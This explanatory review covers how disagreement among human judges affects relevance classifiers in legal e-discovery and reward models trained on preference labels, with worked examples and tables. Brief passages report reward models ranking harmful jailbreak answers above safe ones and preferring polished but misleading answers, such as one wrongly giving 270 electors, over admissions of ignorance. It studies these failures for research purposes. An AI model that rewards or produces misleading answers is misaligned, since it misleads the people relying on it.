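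Labeling borderline documents as relevant also widens the range of examples. The secondary assessor who rejected all 133 documents the primary assessor had accepted for topic 219 would have given a classifier almost nothing to learn from. Preference training can easily use several judges, but it has no obvious equivalent of generous labeling, because accepting one answer in a pair means rejecting the other.

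### When the judges swap roles

A classifier trained on a surrogate's labels might do worse simply because the surrogate is less careful or knows less about the topic. Roegiest and colleagues tested this by swapping the roles, treating the surrogate's labels as the standard and training the classifier on the authority's. Their results still held, so the authority was also a poor stand-in for the surrogate.

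An invented example shows why this points to different conceptions of relevance. In the first case, both judges apply the same standard, but the authority mislabels 5% of documents at random and the surrogate mislabels 25%. The classifier trained on the authority's labels meets that standard on 90% of new documents, while the one trained on the surrogate's labels meets it on 80%. In the second case, neither judge makes mistakes, but they disagree about 20% of documents, and each classifier agrees with the judge who labeled its training data on 90% of new documents. The classifiers' errors are unrelated to the judges' errors and disagreements.

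| Why the judges differ | Judge who scores | Classifier trained by the authority | Classifier trained by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate is careless | Authority | 86% | 77% |
| Surrogate is careless | Surrogate | 70% | 65% |
| Standards differ | Authority | 90% | 74% |
| Standards differ | Surrogate | 74% | 90% |

Roegiest and colleagues found that under each judge's scoring, the classifier trained on that judge's labels did better, as expected if the judges apply different standards. If the surrogate shared the authority's standard but applied it carelessly, the authority's classifier would do better under both judges' scoring, because a good model of the shared standard makes even a careless judge's labels easier to predict. Roegiest's later thesis, *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery*, concludes that surrogates seem inferior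 because of differences of opinion, not because they are worse at recognizing relevance.

Swapping the judges gives good evidence that a classifier learns some of the idiosyncrasies of the judge it was trained on. If it learned only what the two judges had in common, the choice of training judge would matter less.

However, a surrogate who consistently misread the topic would also get the best results from their own classifier, so the swap cannot distinguish a misunderstanding from a difference of opinion. Near-duplicate documents could also give a judge's own classifier an advantage. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, the classifier can repeat a judge's odd decision without learning a general standard.

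### Can a classifier improve on its trainer?

A classifier can learn some of its trainer's habits and still agree with the authority better than the trainer does, because it cannot learn mistakes that follow no pattern and so avoids some of them. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) argues that once a system does very well against one person's labels, it must reproduce the flaws in those labels to score any higher, and it can do that only if the flaws are systematic.

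Cormack and Grossman tested classifiers on the 567,528 documents from the fourth TREC, using the secondary assessors' labels for training and the primary assessors' for scoring. In their method, continuous active learning, the classifier repeatedly selects the documents it ranks as most likely to be relevant, the assessor labels them, and the classifier retrains on the larger set. A stopping rule ends the process well after new relevant documents have become scarce. They simulated the assessor with recorded labels and averaged the results over 49 topics and two secondary assessors.

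| Documents counted as found | Recall | Precision | Documents reviewed per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the assessor would accept in the full collection | 0.57 | 0.69 | 567,528 |
| All that the classifier shows the assessor | 0.94 | 0.06 | 22,911 |
| Those shown that the assessor accepts | 0.55 | 0.81 | 22,911 |
| Those shown, with a second assessor settling disputes between the classifier and the first | 0.64 | 0.82 | 23,662 |

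The last method beat a full manual review on both recall and precision with about 4% of the reading, but partly because of the second assessor. The third row shows the classifier's own effect more clearly. Its selection raised precision from 0.69 to 0.81 and barely changed recall, so it mostly left out documents that the secondary assessor would have accepted but the primary assessor rejected.

On topic 239, the two secondary assessors would have found 34% and 59% of the primary assessor's relevant documents, but the classifiers they trained retrieved relevant documents at nearly the same pace. Cormack and Grossman conclude that their results do not support the saying "garbage in, garbage out".

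This seems to contradict the 2015 study, which they co-wrote with Roegiest. One reason may be that active learning keeps collecting labels, and a reviewer who looks at 23,000 documents per topic will find most of the relevant ones even if the ranking is imperfect. The 2017 experiment also didn't include a classifier trained on the primary assessors' labels. It shows that a weaker surrogate can be almost as useful as a stronger one, but it doesn't measure how much less useful either is than the authority.

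Real assessors might also have labeled the documents differently if the classifier had chosen the order. In a user study for the same thesis, Roegiest found that people were significantly less likely to call a document relevant when the system selected documents it predicted to be relevant than when it selected them at random or selected ones it classified with low confidence. The way training documents are selected can therefore change their labels. Developers might similarly affect judges' preferences by choosing which pairs of answers to show them.

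Cormack and Grossman also compared a classifier with one judge at two times. Roger Christman, a state archivist in Virginia, had reviewed 401,960 emails from a former governor's administration. More than two years later, he relabeled a sample of 2,798 without seeing his earlier decisions. The classifier was trained on his original labels. The table gives the overlap for each of his three tasks.

| Task | His two reviews | Classifier and first review | Classifier and second review |
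|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to preserve for a legal case | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Archival records | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Restricted records | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On the first two tasks, the classifier predicted his later decisions about as well as his own earlier decisions did. It did worse on restricted records. For archival and restricted records, it agreed more with the review it was trained on than with his later one. This could mean that it had learned a standard he later changed, but it could also have memorized individual labels, since it had trained on many of the same emails.

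The most recent test comes from a lawsuit over opioids. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) used a law firm's data on 45,004 documents that junior contract lawyers had labeled. An expert independently labeled a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. A classifier trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels, none from that sample, had an overlap of 0.361 with the expert's labels, compared with 0.322 for the junior lawyers' own labels.

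The classifier's lead over the junior lawyers is small. The paper's error rates imply that the lawyers found about 48 of the expert's 73 documents and accepted about 75 others. If the classifier accepted the same number in total, its overlap with the expert implies that it found about 52, four more than the lawyers. The choice of cut-off can have a larger effect. In the same study, a generative AI tool working from written instructions saw its overlap with the expert rise from 0.275 to 0.421 when the researchers stopped counting its marginal documents as relevant. The classifier's lead fits the idea that a classifier can smooth out its trainers' mistakes, but one case with so few relevant documents cannot establish it.

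### Models of individual judges

In *Relation between Agreement Measures on Human Labeling and Machine Learning Performance*, Passonneau, Lippincott and colleagues (2008) used labels from seven people who had sorted passages about art history into categories. They trained yes/no classifiers, varying whose labels appeared in the training and test data. The classifiers did better on categories that the seven people agreed about more, but they often performed well even where agreement was below the usual recommended level. How well a classifier learned from a person's labels did not correlate with the quality of those labels.

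High accuracy on the training judge's own labels is poor evidence that a model has learned the target concept. A model could easily imitate a judge who applies a crude but consistent rule, such as accepting any passage that contains a date. A judge who makes finer distinctions might be more useful but harder to imitate.

In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence*, Roegiest and McNulty (2019) trained a separate set of models for each of nine lawyers. The lawyers marked passages on five subjects, such as indemnity, in 50 contracts. The lawyers' average kappa with each other was between 0.74 and 0.77. The models trained on their work then marked 20 new contracts, with an average kappa between 0.70 and 0.74. Roegiest and McNulty conclude that the models imperfectly learned the kinds of behavior their trainers showed.

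Another of their results makes this less certain. Two of the lawyers marked the new contracts themselves, and their kappas with their own models were only 0.56 and 0.67. The models apparently agreed with each other more than with these two lawyers. They may have learned mainly what the lawyers had in common, or made similar mistakes because they were the same type of model. To detect personal standards, the researchers needed to check whether each lawyer agreed more with their own model than with a colleague's. The lawyers also worked for the same company and used the same definitions, which left less room for their standards to differ.

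In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) tried to copy individual assessors in order to label documents that new search systems retrieve but that nobody judged when the test collection was built. For each topic, they adjusted a separate copy of monoT5, a neural network already trained to rank documents, using the labels of the one assessor who had judged that topic. They wanted each model to fit its assessor closely, which developers ordinarily try to avoid.

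They first used 47 topics from a 2004 collection, with about 1,200 training labels per topic. The average F1, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.88 on the same assessors' remaining labels. They then tested smaller training sets on a 2020 collection. The table compares their models with GPT-4o under the better of two sets of instructions. Spearman's rho compares two rankings, here based on nDCG over the first ten results, on a scale from −1 to 1. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement and is similar to kappa.

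| How the missing labels are filled in | Spearman's rho with the official system ranking | Krippendorff's alpha with the official labels |
|---|---|---|
| Count every one as not relevant | −0.28 | −0.48 |
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o with instructions and eight examples | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Topic model with 128 labels | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Topic model with 256 labels | 0.95 | 0.69 |

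With 128 labels per topic, the models considerably improved the comparison between systems, but their agreement on individual labels was no better than GPT-4o's with eight examples. Agreement was clearly higher with 256 labels, though part of that gain may have come from having fewer documents left to predict, since the training documents seem to have kept their human labels.

Gienapp and colleagues argue that they can model a human rater very precisely with relatively few labels. But the same assessor supplied the training and test labels, so their evidence doesn't show whether the models learned that person's standards. A model that had learned only what any careful reader would consider relevant to the topic might also have scored well. Parry and colleagues' new labels would allow a better test because they are for the 2019 collection, which Gienapp and colleagues also used. If the models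 learned the original assessors' personal standards, they should agree more with those assessors than with the new judges, even after accounting for any difference in how predictable the two sets of labels are.

Gienapp and colleagues warn against using these models inside a search system, which they say would be equivalent to training on the test set. A system built on these models could score well by matching the original assessors' particular tastes.

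### From search classifiers to reward models

Most of the classifiers in the legal studies were much simpler than a modern reward model. Many rank documents by adding up weights for the words they contain, so they can learn that a judge cares about exports but would struggle to learn that the judge dislikes a condescending tone. A reward model built on a large language model can represent such preferences, so it can learn more of a judge's idiosyncrasies. Its pretraining also helps it predict what most people mean by a request, which could make it less dependent on any one judge. Gienapp and colleagues used a pretrained network, but it had only 222 million parameters and they never scored it against a second judge.

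A bigger difference is that each of these models learns a single topic or category. If a surrogate reads a request about textile imports too narrowly, only the classifier for that request is affected. A reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a judge's general preference for long or formal answers can affect the model's scores on subjects the judge never saw. The role swap shows that a model can learn one person's interpretation of a topic, but it doesn't test whether a preference learned on one subject carries over to another.

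Two assessors who would rank documents in the same order can still disagree about many yes/no labels because one is more generous. This may explain some of the drop in performance when a classifier is trained on a surrogate's labels. When judges choose between two answers instead, generosity alone can't make them disagree. They must rank the answers differently, unless one of them has made a mistake or sees no difference between the answers.

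## Training experiments on preference data with known disagreement

In ordinary preference data, researchers can only guess which disagreements are mistakes. To know the source of the disagreement, they can create it themselves, by flipping a known share of the labels or pooling judges with known tastes, and then test what the trained model has learned. Datasets that keep every judge's vote allow a weaker version of this test, because they show which pairs the judges disagreed on but not why.

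### Random errors and patterned errors

Computational linguists long treated a kappa of 0.8 as a sign that hand-labeled data were good enough to use, and 0.67 as tolerable. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) showed with a simulation that no such threshold is safe for training data, because kappa doesn't measure whether the disagreement follows a pattern.

They generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one correct label out of five possible labels. They then corrupted the labels, as a human labeler might, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items. They tested it on the other 1,000 twice, first against the corrupted labels, which are all a researcher normally has, and then against the correct ones. They repeated this at 200 levels of corruption, covering kappas from 0 to 1.

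When the errors were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, even at low kappas, because the errors had no pattern for it to learn. When the simulated labeler instead overused the rarest label, the network learned to overuse it too. At low kappas, its measured accuracy was then too high, because repeating the labeler's mistakes counted as correct. This happened only below a kappa of about 0.55 when the feature predicted the correct label very well, but it could happen even above 0.8 when the feature predicted it only weakly.

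A made-up example shows the same effect in preference data. A judge's choices match the target concept on 80% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.60 if the left and right answers win equally often. The other 20% are either random slips or pairs in which the judge picked a worse answer because it used bullet points, which this judge always prefers. Suppose a model learns every pattern in the labels and none of the slips.

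| Judge's errors | Kappa with the target concept | Model's accuracy on the judge's new labels | Model's accuracy on the target concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 0.60 | 80% | 100% |
| Always picks bullet points | 0.60 | 100% | 80% |

Reidsma and Carletta suggest checking for patterns in disagreement by taking only the items on which two labelers disagree and testing whether one labeler's label predicts the other's. This doesn't work for choices between two answers, because when two judges disagree, one's choice determines the other's. A developer would have to test instead whether the disagreements correlate with something else, such as length, formatting or the judge's identity.

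### Flipping preference labels

Experiments on reward models often add random errors to the preference labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to swap the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed share of randomly selected pairs. The paper uses these swaps to represent labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random swaps imitate accidental mistakes reasonably well but subjective judgments poorly, because people with different tastes don't disagree at random.

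Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu then trained two reward models on the altered data, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and a version of Gemma with two billion. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% with 30% flipped, and fell to chance only at 50%.

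The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when Wu had flipped about 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. This broadly fits the theory that random flips shrink the gaps long before they change the order. But in an ideal fit, the gap would halve at 25% flipped labels, so Gemma's gap shrank more slowly than the formula predicts.

Flipped labels can do damage even when the reward model's accuracy stays steady, so a developer who checks only accuracy could miss it. With 10% of the labels flipped, the model reversed its preference on 11% of pairs, although some reversals would probably occur between any two training runs. According to *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), Gao, Alon and Metzler found in 2024 that a 10% increase in flipped labels could reduce the win rate of the resulting language model by 30%.

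Wu also found that the correlation between scores and length rose as the labels got worse, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped. Wu describes the scores at that point as ordered by length, which is too strong for a correlation of 0.39. Labels that are half flipped contain no information about what the judges liked, so the link with length must come from the network, the training procedure or chance.

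In another test, Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with either the largest or the smallest gaps between scores. Flipping the clear pairs left most of what the models had learned intact, but flipping the close ones nearly destroyed it. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing most to learning. That can't fully explain the result, since the training loss is largest when a label contradicts a clear preference. The test is also harsher than real life, because Wu flipped every close pair in the group, whereas judges who can't tell two answers apart would get about half of them right.

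Real errors probably cluster on difficult pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* builds this into a training method. The method assumes that a judge first labels a pair according to their true preference, and that the label may then flip with a probability that depends on the pair. A classifier estimates this probability from the pair's features.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also predicts more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts, and estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise. That estimate is hard to accept if "noise" means wrong labels. A researcher who never made a mistake would then agree with only 61% of the labels, but Wu cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the labelers. The estimate is more believable if noise also includes pairs with no clear winner.

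### Two judges with opposite tastes

In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two judges who compare cups of coffee at different temperatures. One likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. The data record the two temperatures and the choice, but not who made it. When they fitted a model that assumes a single judge, it learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither judge enjoys.

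The Borda count helps explain this. The temperature scale ran from −10 to 10, with the judges' favorites centered on −2.5 and 2.5. Suppose each judge supplies half the choices and always picks the cup closer to their favorite, and the cups are spread evenly over the scale. A cup at −2.5 wins all of the first judge's comparisons and half of the second's, for an average of 75%. A cup at 0 wins 75% of each judge's comparisons. Every temperature between the two favorites has the same average, so training does not steer the model away from the middle.

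For comparison, Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a single judge who likes both iced and hot coffee, and the model learned both favorites correctly. This judge picks either one over lukewarm coffee, whereas each of the two separate judges picks lukewarm coffee over the other's favorite.

The researchers repeated the experiment with sentences. They trained one language model on sentences of up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and another on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then used them to judge about 33,000 pairs. A third model, trained on their pooled choices, wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either judge did. When a single simulated judge favored both short and long sentences, the trained model wrote mostly short and long ones.

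Dumoulin and colleagues also tried to separate the two judges without knowing who had made each choice. Their method worked with the coffee data but failed with sentences.

### Giving each answer a mean and a spread

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, which it usually describes by a mean and a spread (the standard deviation). The mean is the answer's average score, and the spread shows how much the score varies with things the model can't see. In the version that Siththaranjan and colleagues call the mean-and-variance model, the chance that a judge picks A is

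P(A over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Suppose A's mean is one point above B's. If both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If A's spread is 2, it wins only 69% of the time, even though its average lead is the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where the known hidden context was whether a label recorded helpfulness or harmlessness. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that came from differences between the answers' mean scores. It is 1 if hidden context makes no difference. It was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on both.

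The drop shows that the model detected the conflict without labels identifying it. An r² value is harder to interpret on its own. A second type of model, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same datasets, so an r² of 0.53 meant mixed tasks in one type of model and a single task in the other.

A wide spread doesn't show whether judges differ in taste, follow different instructions or are inconsistent. It also isn't meant to represent the model's uncertainty from having too few examples, which, unlike lasting disagreement between judges, should shrink as the data grow.

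Even so, the spread can be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The model with a fixed set of scores did so for 32% when the researchers compared average scores and 13% when they compared the low end of each answer's range. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. Using the low end penalizes any answer that divides judges, so it could also suppress harmless answers that a minority values highly.

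### Majority labels against all labels

When several judges rate each pair, a developer can train on the majority's choice or on every vote. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They measured each model's confidence on about 500 new pairs from each dataset. Confidence is the model's predicted chance that the answer it scores higher is preferred, so 0.50 means no preference.

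| Judges' votes on the pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most judges called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Judges diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Judges diverged, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

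The models were almost as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones, and sometimes more. Training on all the votes lowered their confidence about equally on both kinds of pairs. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't fully explain this failure, since it can represent a split vote as a small gap between scores. The models also seem to have predicted poorly from the text which new pairs would divide people.

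Zhang and colleagues measured this directly using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a contested pair as more divisive than an agreed pair. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. For the Bradley–Terry models, the researchers treated a smaller gap between scores as a sign of disagreement. On MultiPref, these models scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels, slightly worse than guessing. Two larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, also did worse than guessing, scoring 0.494 and 0.400.

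Zhang and colleagues' own mean-and-spread model reached an AUROC of 0.615, an improvement of 0.16, and predicted judges' choices as accurately as the Bradley–Terry model. On HelpSteer2, the improvement was 0.10. An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest, since the model, given one contested and one uncontested pair, would pick out the contested one only about 62% of the time.

Part of the improvement probably comes from better use of the labels. Zhang and colleagues trained their model to predict whether a judge would call a pair a tie, prefer one answer slightly, or prefer one strongly. The model treats a score difference of less than 0.5 as a tie and one of 1.5 or more as a strong preference. The table shows what these thresholds imply for two pairs whose answers have equal means.

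| Spread of the score difference | Ties | Slight preferences | Strong preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | Less than 1% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% | 45% |

In both cases, each answer gets half the votes that aren't ties. A model trained only on winners and losers could not distinguish judges who hardly care from judges who strongly favor opposite answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained a mean-and-spread model on winners and losers alone, using Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, its AUROC on MultiPref was 0.549. Its accuracy at predicting choices was 53%, compared with 66% for their own model.

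### Why choices alone don't fix the spread

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* gives a mathematical reason why the spread is hard to learn from choices alone. In the formula for P(A over B), doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the choices can't determine how large the spreads are. In the paper's experiments, a standard model also learned means and spreads that were strongly correlated, so it had not clearly separated an answer's quality from how divisive it was.

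The paper solves this by adding two fixed standards, called anchors, and recording whether each answer meets them. Suppose the low standard is a score of 0 and the high one is 1. If an answer has an 84% chance of meeting the low standard and a 50% chance of meeting the high one, its mean must be 1 and its spread 1. If the chances are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. Doubling the means and spreads would now change the predictions, because the standards stay fixed.

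People could supply these ratings, but in the experiments they came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek's language models. The spread may therefore partly reflect how those systems rate similar answers rather than how much people disagree.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, for models based on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama. "Vote shares" means training on the fraction of judges who chose each answer, which keeps the information in all the votes.

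| Training method | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Mean and spread, two anchors | 78.4% to 82.1% | 79.9% to 83.8% |

The anchors improved accuracy, but perhaps only because strong AI systems supplied extra information about quality. RewardBench doesn't test whether the spreads match human disagreement.

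Neither training on majority labels nor training on vote shares consistently produced more accurate models. On a second benchmark, however, models trained on majority labels gave worse probabilities. For models trained on MultiPref, the average squared error was 0.295 with majority labels and 0.236 with vote shares. The majority-label model did worse than always predicting 50%, which would give an error of 0.25.

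### Treating dissent as unreliability

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, make nearly the opposite assumption to a distributional model. They assume that each pair has one correct preference and that a label that differs from it is an error. Their method estimates each judge's reliability, which is the chance that the judge's label is correct, while training a language model on the same labels. It alternates between two steps:

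1. For each label, it calculates the chance w that the label is correct: w = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r)). Here p is the probability that the language model's current preferences give to the judge's choice, and r is the judge's reliability.
2. It trains the language model with a weight of w on the judge's choice and 1 − w on the opposite choice, and moves r toward the average w of that judge's labels.

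Suppose the model gives a judge's choice a 20% chance of being right. If the judge's reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69 and the label still counts in favor of that choice. If the reliability is 0.6, w is 0.27, so training pushes the model toward the answer the judge rejected.

Cao and colleagues applied this to the 227 judges in MultiPref. Most received a reliability close to 1, but there was a group with much lower values whatever starting assumption the researchers used. The method also raised the language models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which another language model picks the better answer, from 39% to 44% for a Llama model and from 26% to 29% for a Mistral model.

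Some of the labels the method rejects are clearly wrong. In one example from another dataset, the prompt asked for a single number. The preferred answer gave the right number but then invented and answered a series of unrelated problems. The method gave this label a 4% chance of being correct.

The researchers also tested the reliability estimates directly by treating GPT-4o's labels as correct and randomly flipping some of them. The estimates closely followed the true error rates. But the simulation included no judges with different tastes, so it couldn't show how the method would treat them.

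A simple calculation suggests that it would treat them badly. Suppose half the pairs have an undisputed winner, and the other half compare a concise answer with a detailed one. Most judges prefer concise answers, a minority prefers detailed ones, and one careless judge clicks at random. If the model learns the majority's taste, the estimates settle at these values:

| Judge | Matches the majority on undisputed pairs | Matches the majority on questions of taste | Estimated reliability |
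|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the majority | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Member of the minority | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Careless judge | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

The minority judges never make a mistake by their own standard, yet they get the same reliability as the careless judge. At a reliability of 0.50, the formula reduces to w = p, so a label adds nothing to the model's own prediction. The method then ignores the minority's labels even on pairs where everyone would agree with them. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training would at least reflect the minority's votes in a smaller score gap between the concise and detailed answers.

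It isn't known whether the low-reliability judges in MultiPref are careless or share a minority taste. Zhang and colleagues traced many disagreements in the same dataset to style and unclear requests, which makes a shared taste plausible. Measuring how often these judges agree with each other on the pairs they have in common could help answer the question, since careless judges would agree only about as often as chance predicts. The higher win rates can't distinguish the two explanations, because a language model whose preferences match the majority's would produce higher win rates after the removal of either kind of judge.

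*RLTHF* (2025) applies a similar assumption more bluntly. It reversed every human label that its model disagreed with, 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of summaries, and treated the result as the truth. Language models trained on the altered data improved more than those trained on the original data. The paper concludes that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. But the reversals also made the data more consistent and therefore easier to learn, so the improvement doesn't show that the people were wrong.

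### Simulated judges and real people

Controlled mixtures are good at identifying causes. In Dumoulin and colleagues' sentence experiment, the pairs came from the same source and only the judging differed, so mixing the two judges must have caused the medium-length sentences. But the researchers chose the number of tastes and how much they differed, so the experiment can't show how often a real dataset produces such a compromise.

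Simulated judges may also disagree in different ways than people do. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked a Llama model for ten judgments on each training pair, to stand in for ten people. They then trained a reward model to score the two responses further apart when the ten judgments agreed. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and human estimates of popularity rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer.

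The human estimates were also indirect, because three people guessed how many out of ten would prefer each answer. The ten simulated judgments differed only because the language model's output was partly random, so they resemble one hesitant judge more than ten people with different values. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether language models can represent the variety of human preferences.

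Most simulations also give each judge a fixed taste. Wu tested how firmly people hold their preferences by asking 50 participants to choose between AI answers and then explain their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected answer and described it as the participant's choice. Participants noticed 9% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

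The experiment suggests that many people could defend either answer, which a simulated judge with a fixed taste would not do. It doesn't show that the original choices were meaningless, because the swap came after the choice. Some participants' explanations still fitted the answer they had really picked, and others may have noticed the swap without mentioning it.

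## Reward models scored by judges who did not train them

If a reward model has learned the habits of the people who trained it, it should agree less with other people. Developers can test this by scoring the model against new judges, but they first need to know the highest score possible.

### How accurate a perfect model could be

In the earlier example where each judge has an 84% chance of picking the same answer, two judges match each other only 73% of the time. A model that always picks that answer will match a random judge 84% of the time, and no model can do better from the text alone. A reward model with 80% accuracy would therefore exceed the rate of agreement between judges by seven points, even if it had learned only the majority's view, which could include a preference for long answers.

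Papers usually report how often judges agree, and that fixes the ceiling only roughly. If m is the share of judges who pick the more popular answer, then for a single pair

agreement between two judges = m² + (1 − m)²

highest possible accuracy = m

If m is the same for every pair and judges agree at a rate a, the ceiling is (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2, which gives 84% when a is 73%. If judges are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%, they also agree 73% of the time, but the ceiling is only 73%, because even a perfect model matches only half the judges on a split pair. Every other mix of pairs with 73% agreement has a ceiling between these two, so a model with 73% accuracy could be at the ceiling or as much as eleven points below it.

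### Labelers and the researchers who hired them

The people who design a reward model can serve as new judges. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had labelers from Scale AI pick the best of four texts. The labelers were supposed to pick the happiest continuation of a story in one task and the best summary of a Reddit post in another. Two of the researchers later labeled a sample of the same items.

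On the summaries, labelers agreed with each other 46% of the time and with the researchers 38% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time. (The paper's main text gives 46% as the agreement between researchers and labelers, but its detailed table lists that figure for pairs of labelers.) This suggests that the labelers shared a standard that the researchers didn't, though the sample was small and chance may have played a part.

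Labelers preferred the trained model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, yet the model mostly copied whole sentences from the post. Ziegler and colleagues had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and they suspected that some labelers judged accuracy mainly by checking for copied text because that was quick. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. Still, more judges with the same habit would only have confirmed the model's high score. The researchers call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it.

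A year later, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to close the gap by training the labelers. New labelers practiced on shared examples and saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They also answered labelers' questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. On one set of comparisons, the trained labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

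Taking the majority choice of three labelers also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%. By the formula above, it would have risen to about 78% if each labeler and researcher had differed independently from a common view. A majority vote can't remove a habit that most labelers share, so the closeness of these two figures is some evidence that the labelers shared few habits that the researchers lacked.

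Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its researchers selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers checked afterwards, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

These percentages are hard to compare because picking at random from four texts gives 25% agreement and picking from two gives 50%. The table converts the agreement percentages to kappa, assuming that judges choose each position equally often.

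| Study and task | Judges compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, happiest of four continuations | Labeler and researcher | 44% | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four summaries | Labeler and researcher | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four summaries | Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two summaries | Labeler and researcher | 77% | 0.54 |
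| Stiennon and colleagues, better of two summaries | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| Anthropic's study, choice between two chatbot replies | Crowdworker and researcher | 63% | 0.26 |

The comparison is still rough, because agreement varied. Stiennon and colleagues found that it ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the labeler and on how similar the two summaries were.

### When a model beats a person

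Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model matched individual labelers 70.8% of the time on one set of summaries, slightly more often than labelers matched each other (68.6%). By the formulas above, the ceiling for that set is between 69% and 80%. A vote among at least three other labelers matched a labeler 74.4% of the time, somewhat more often than the model did, so the ceiling is probably at least that high.

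The same model matched the researchers 78.0% of the time, although labelers had supplied the training data. This may not show that it learned the researchers' standard, because the two figures probably come from different pairs, and the researchers' pairs may have been easier. The labelers also matched the researchers more often (77.7%) than they matched each other. If everyone had judged the same pairs independently, those rates would require the researchers to agree with each other at least 91% of the time, far above the 73% they reported.

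On a separate set of comparisons testing helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Anthropic's preference model picked the intended answer 86% of the time, while another group had reported an average human score of 75%. The model was confidently wrong on three comparisons, each time preferring a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers gave the total number of US presidential electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win.

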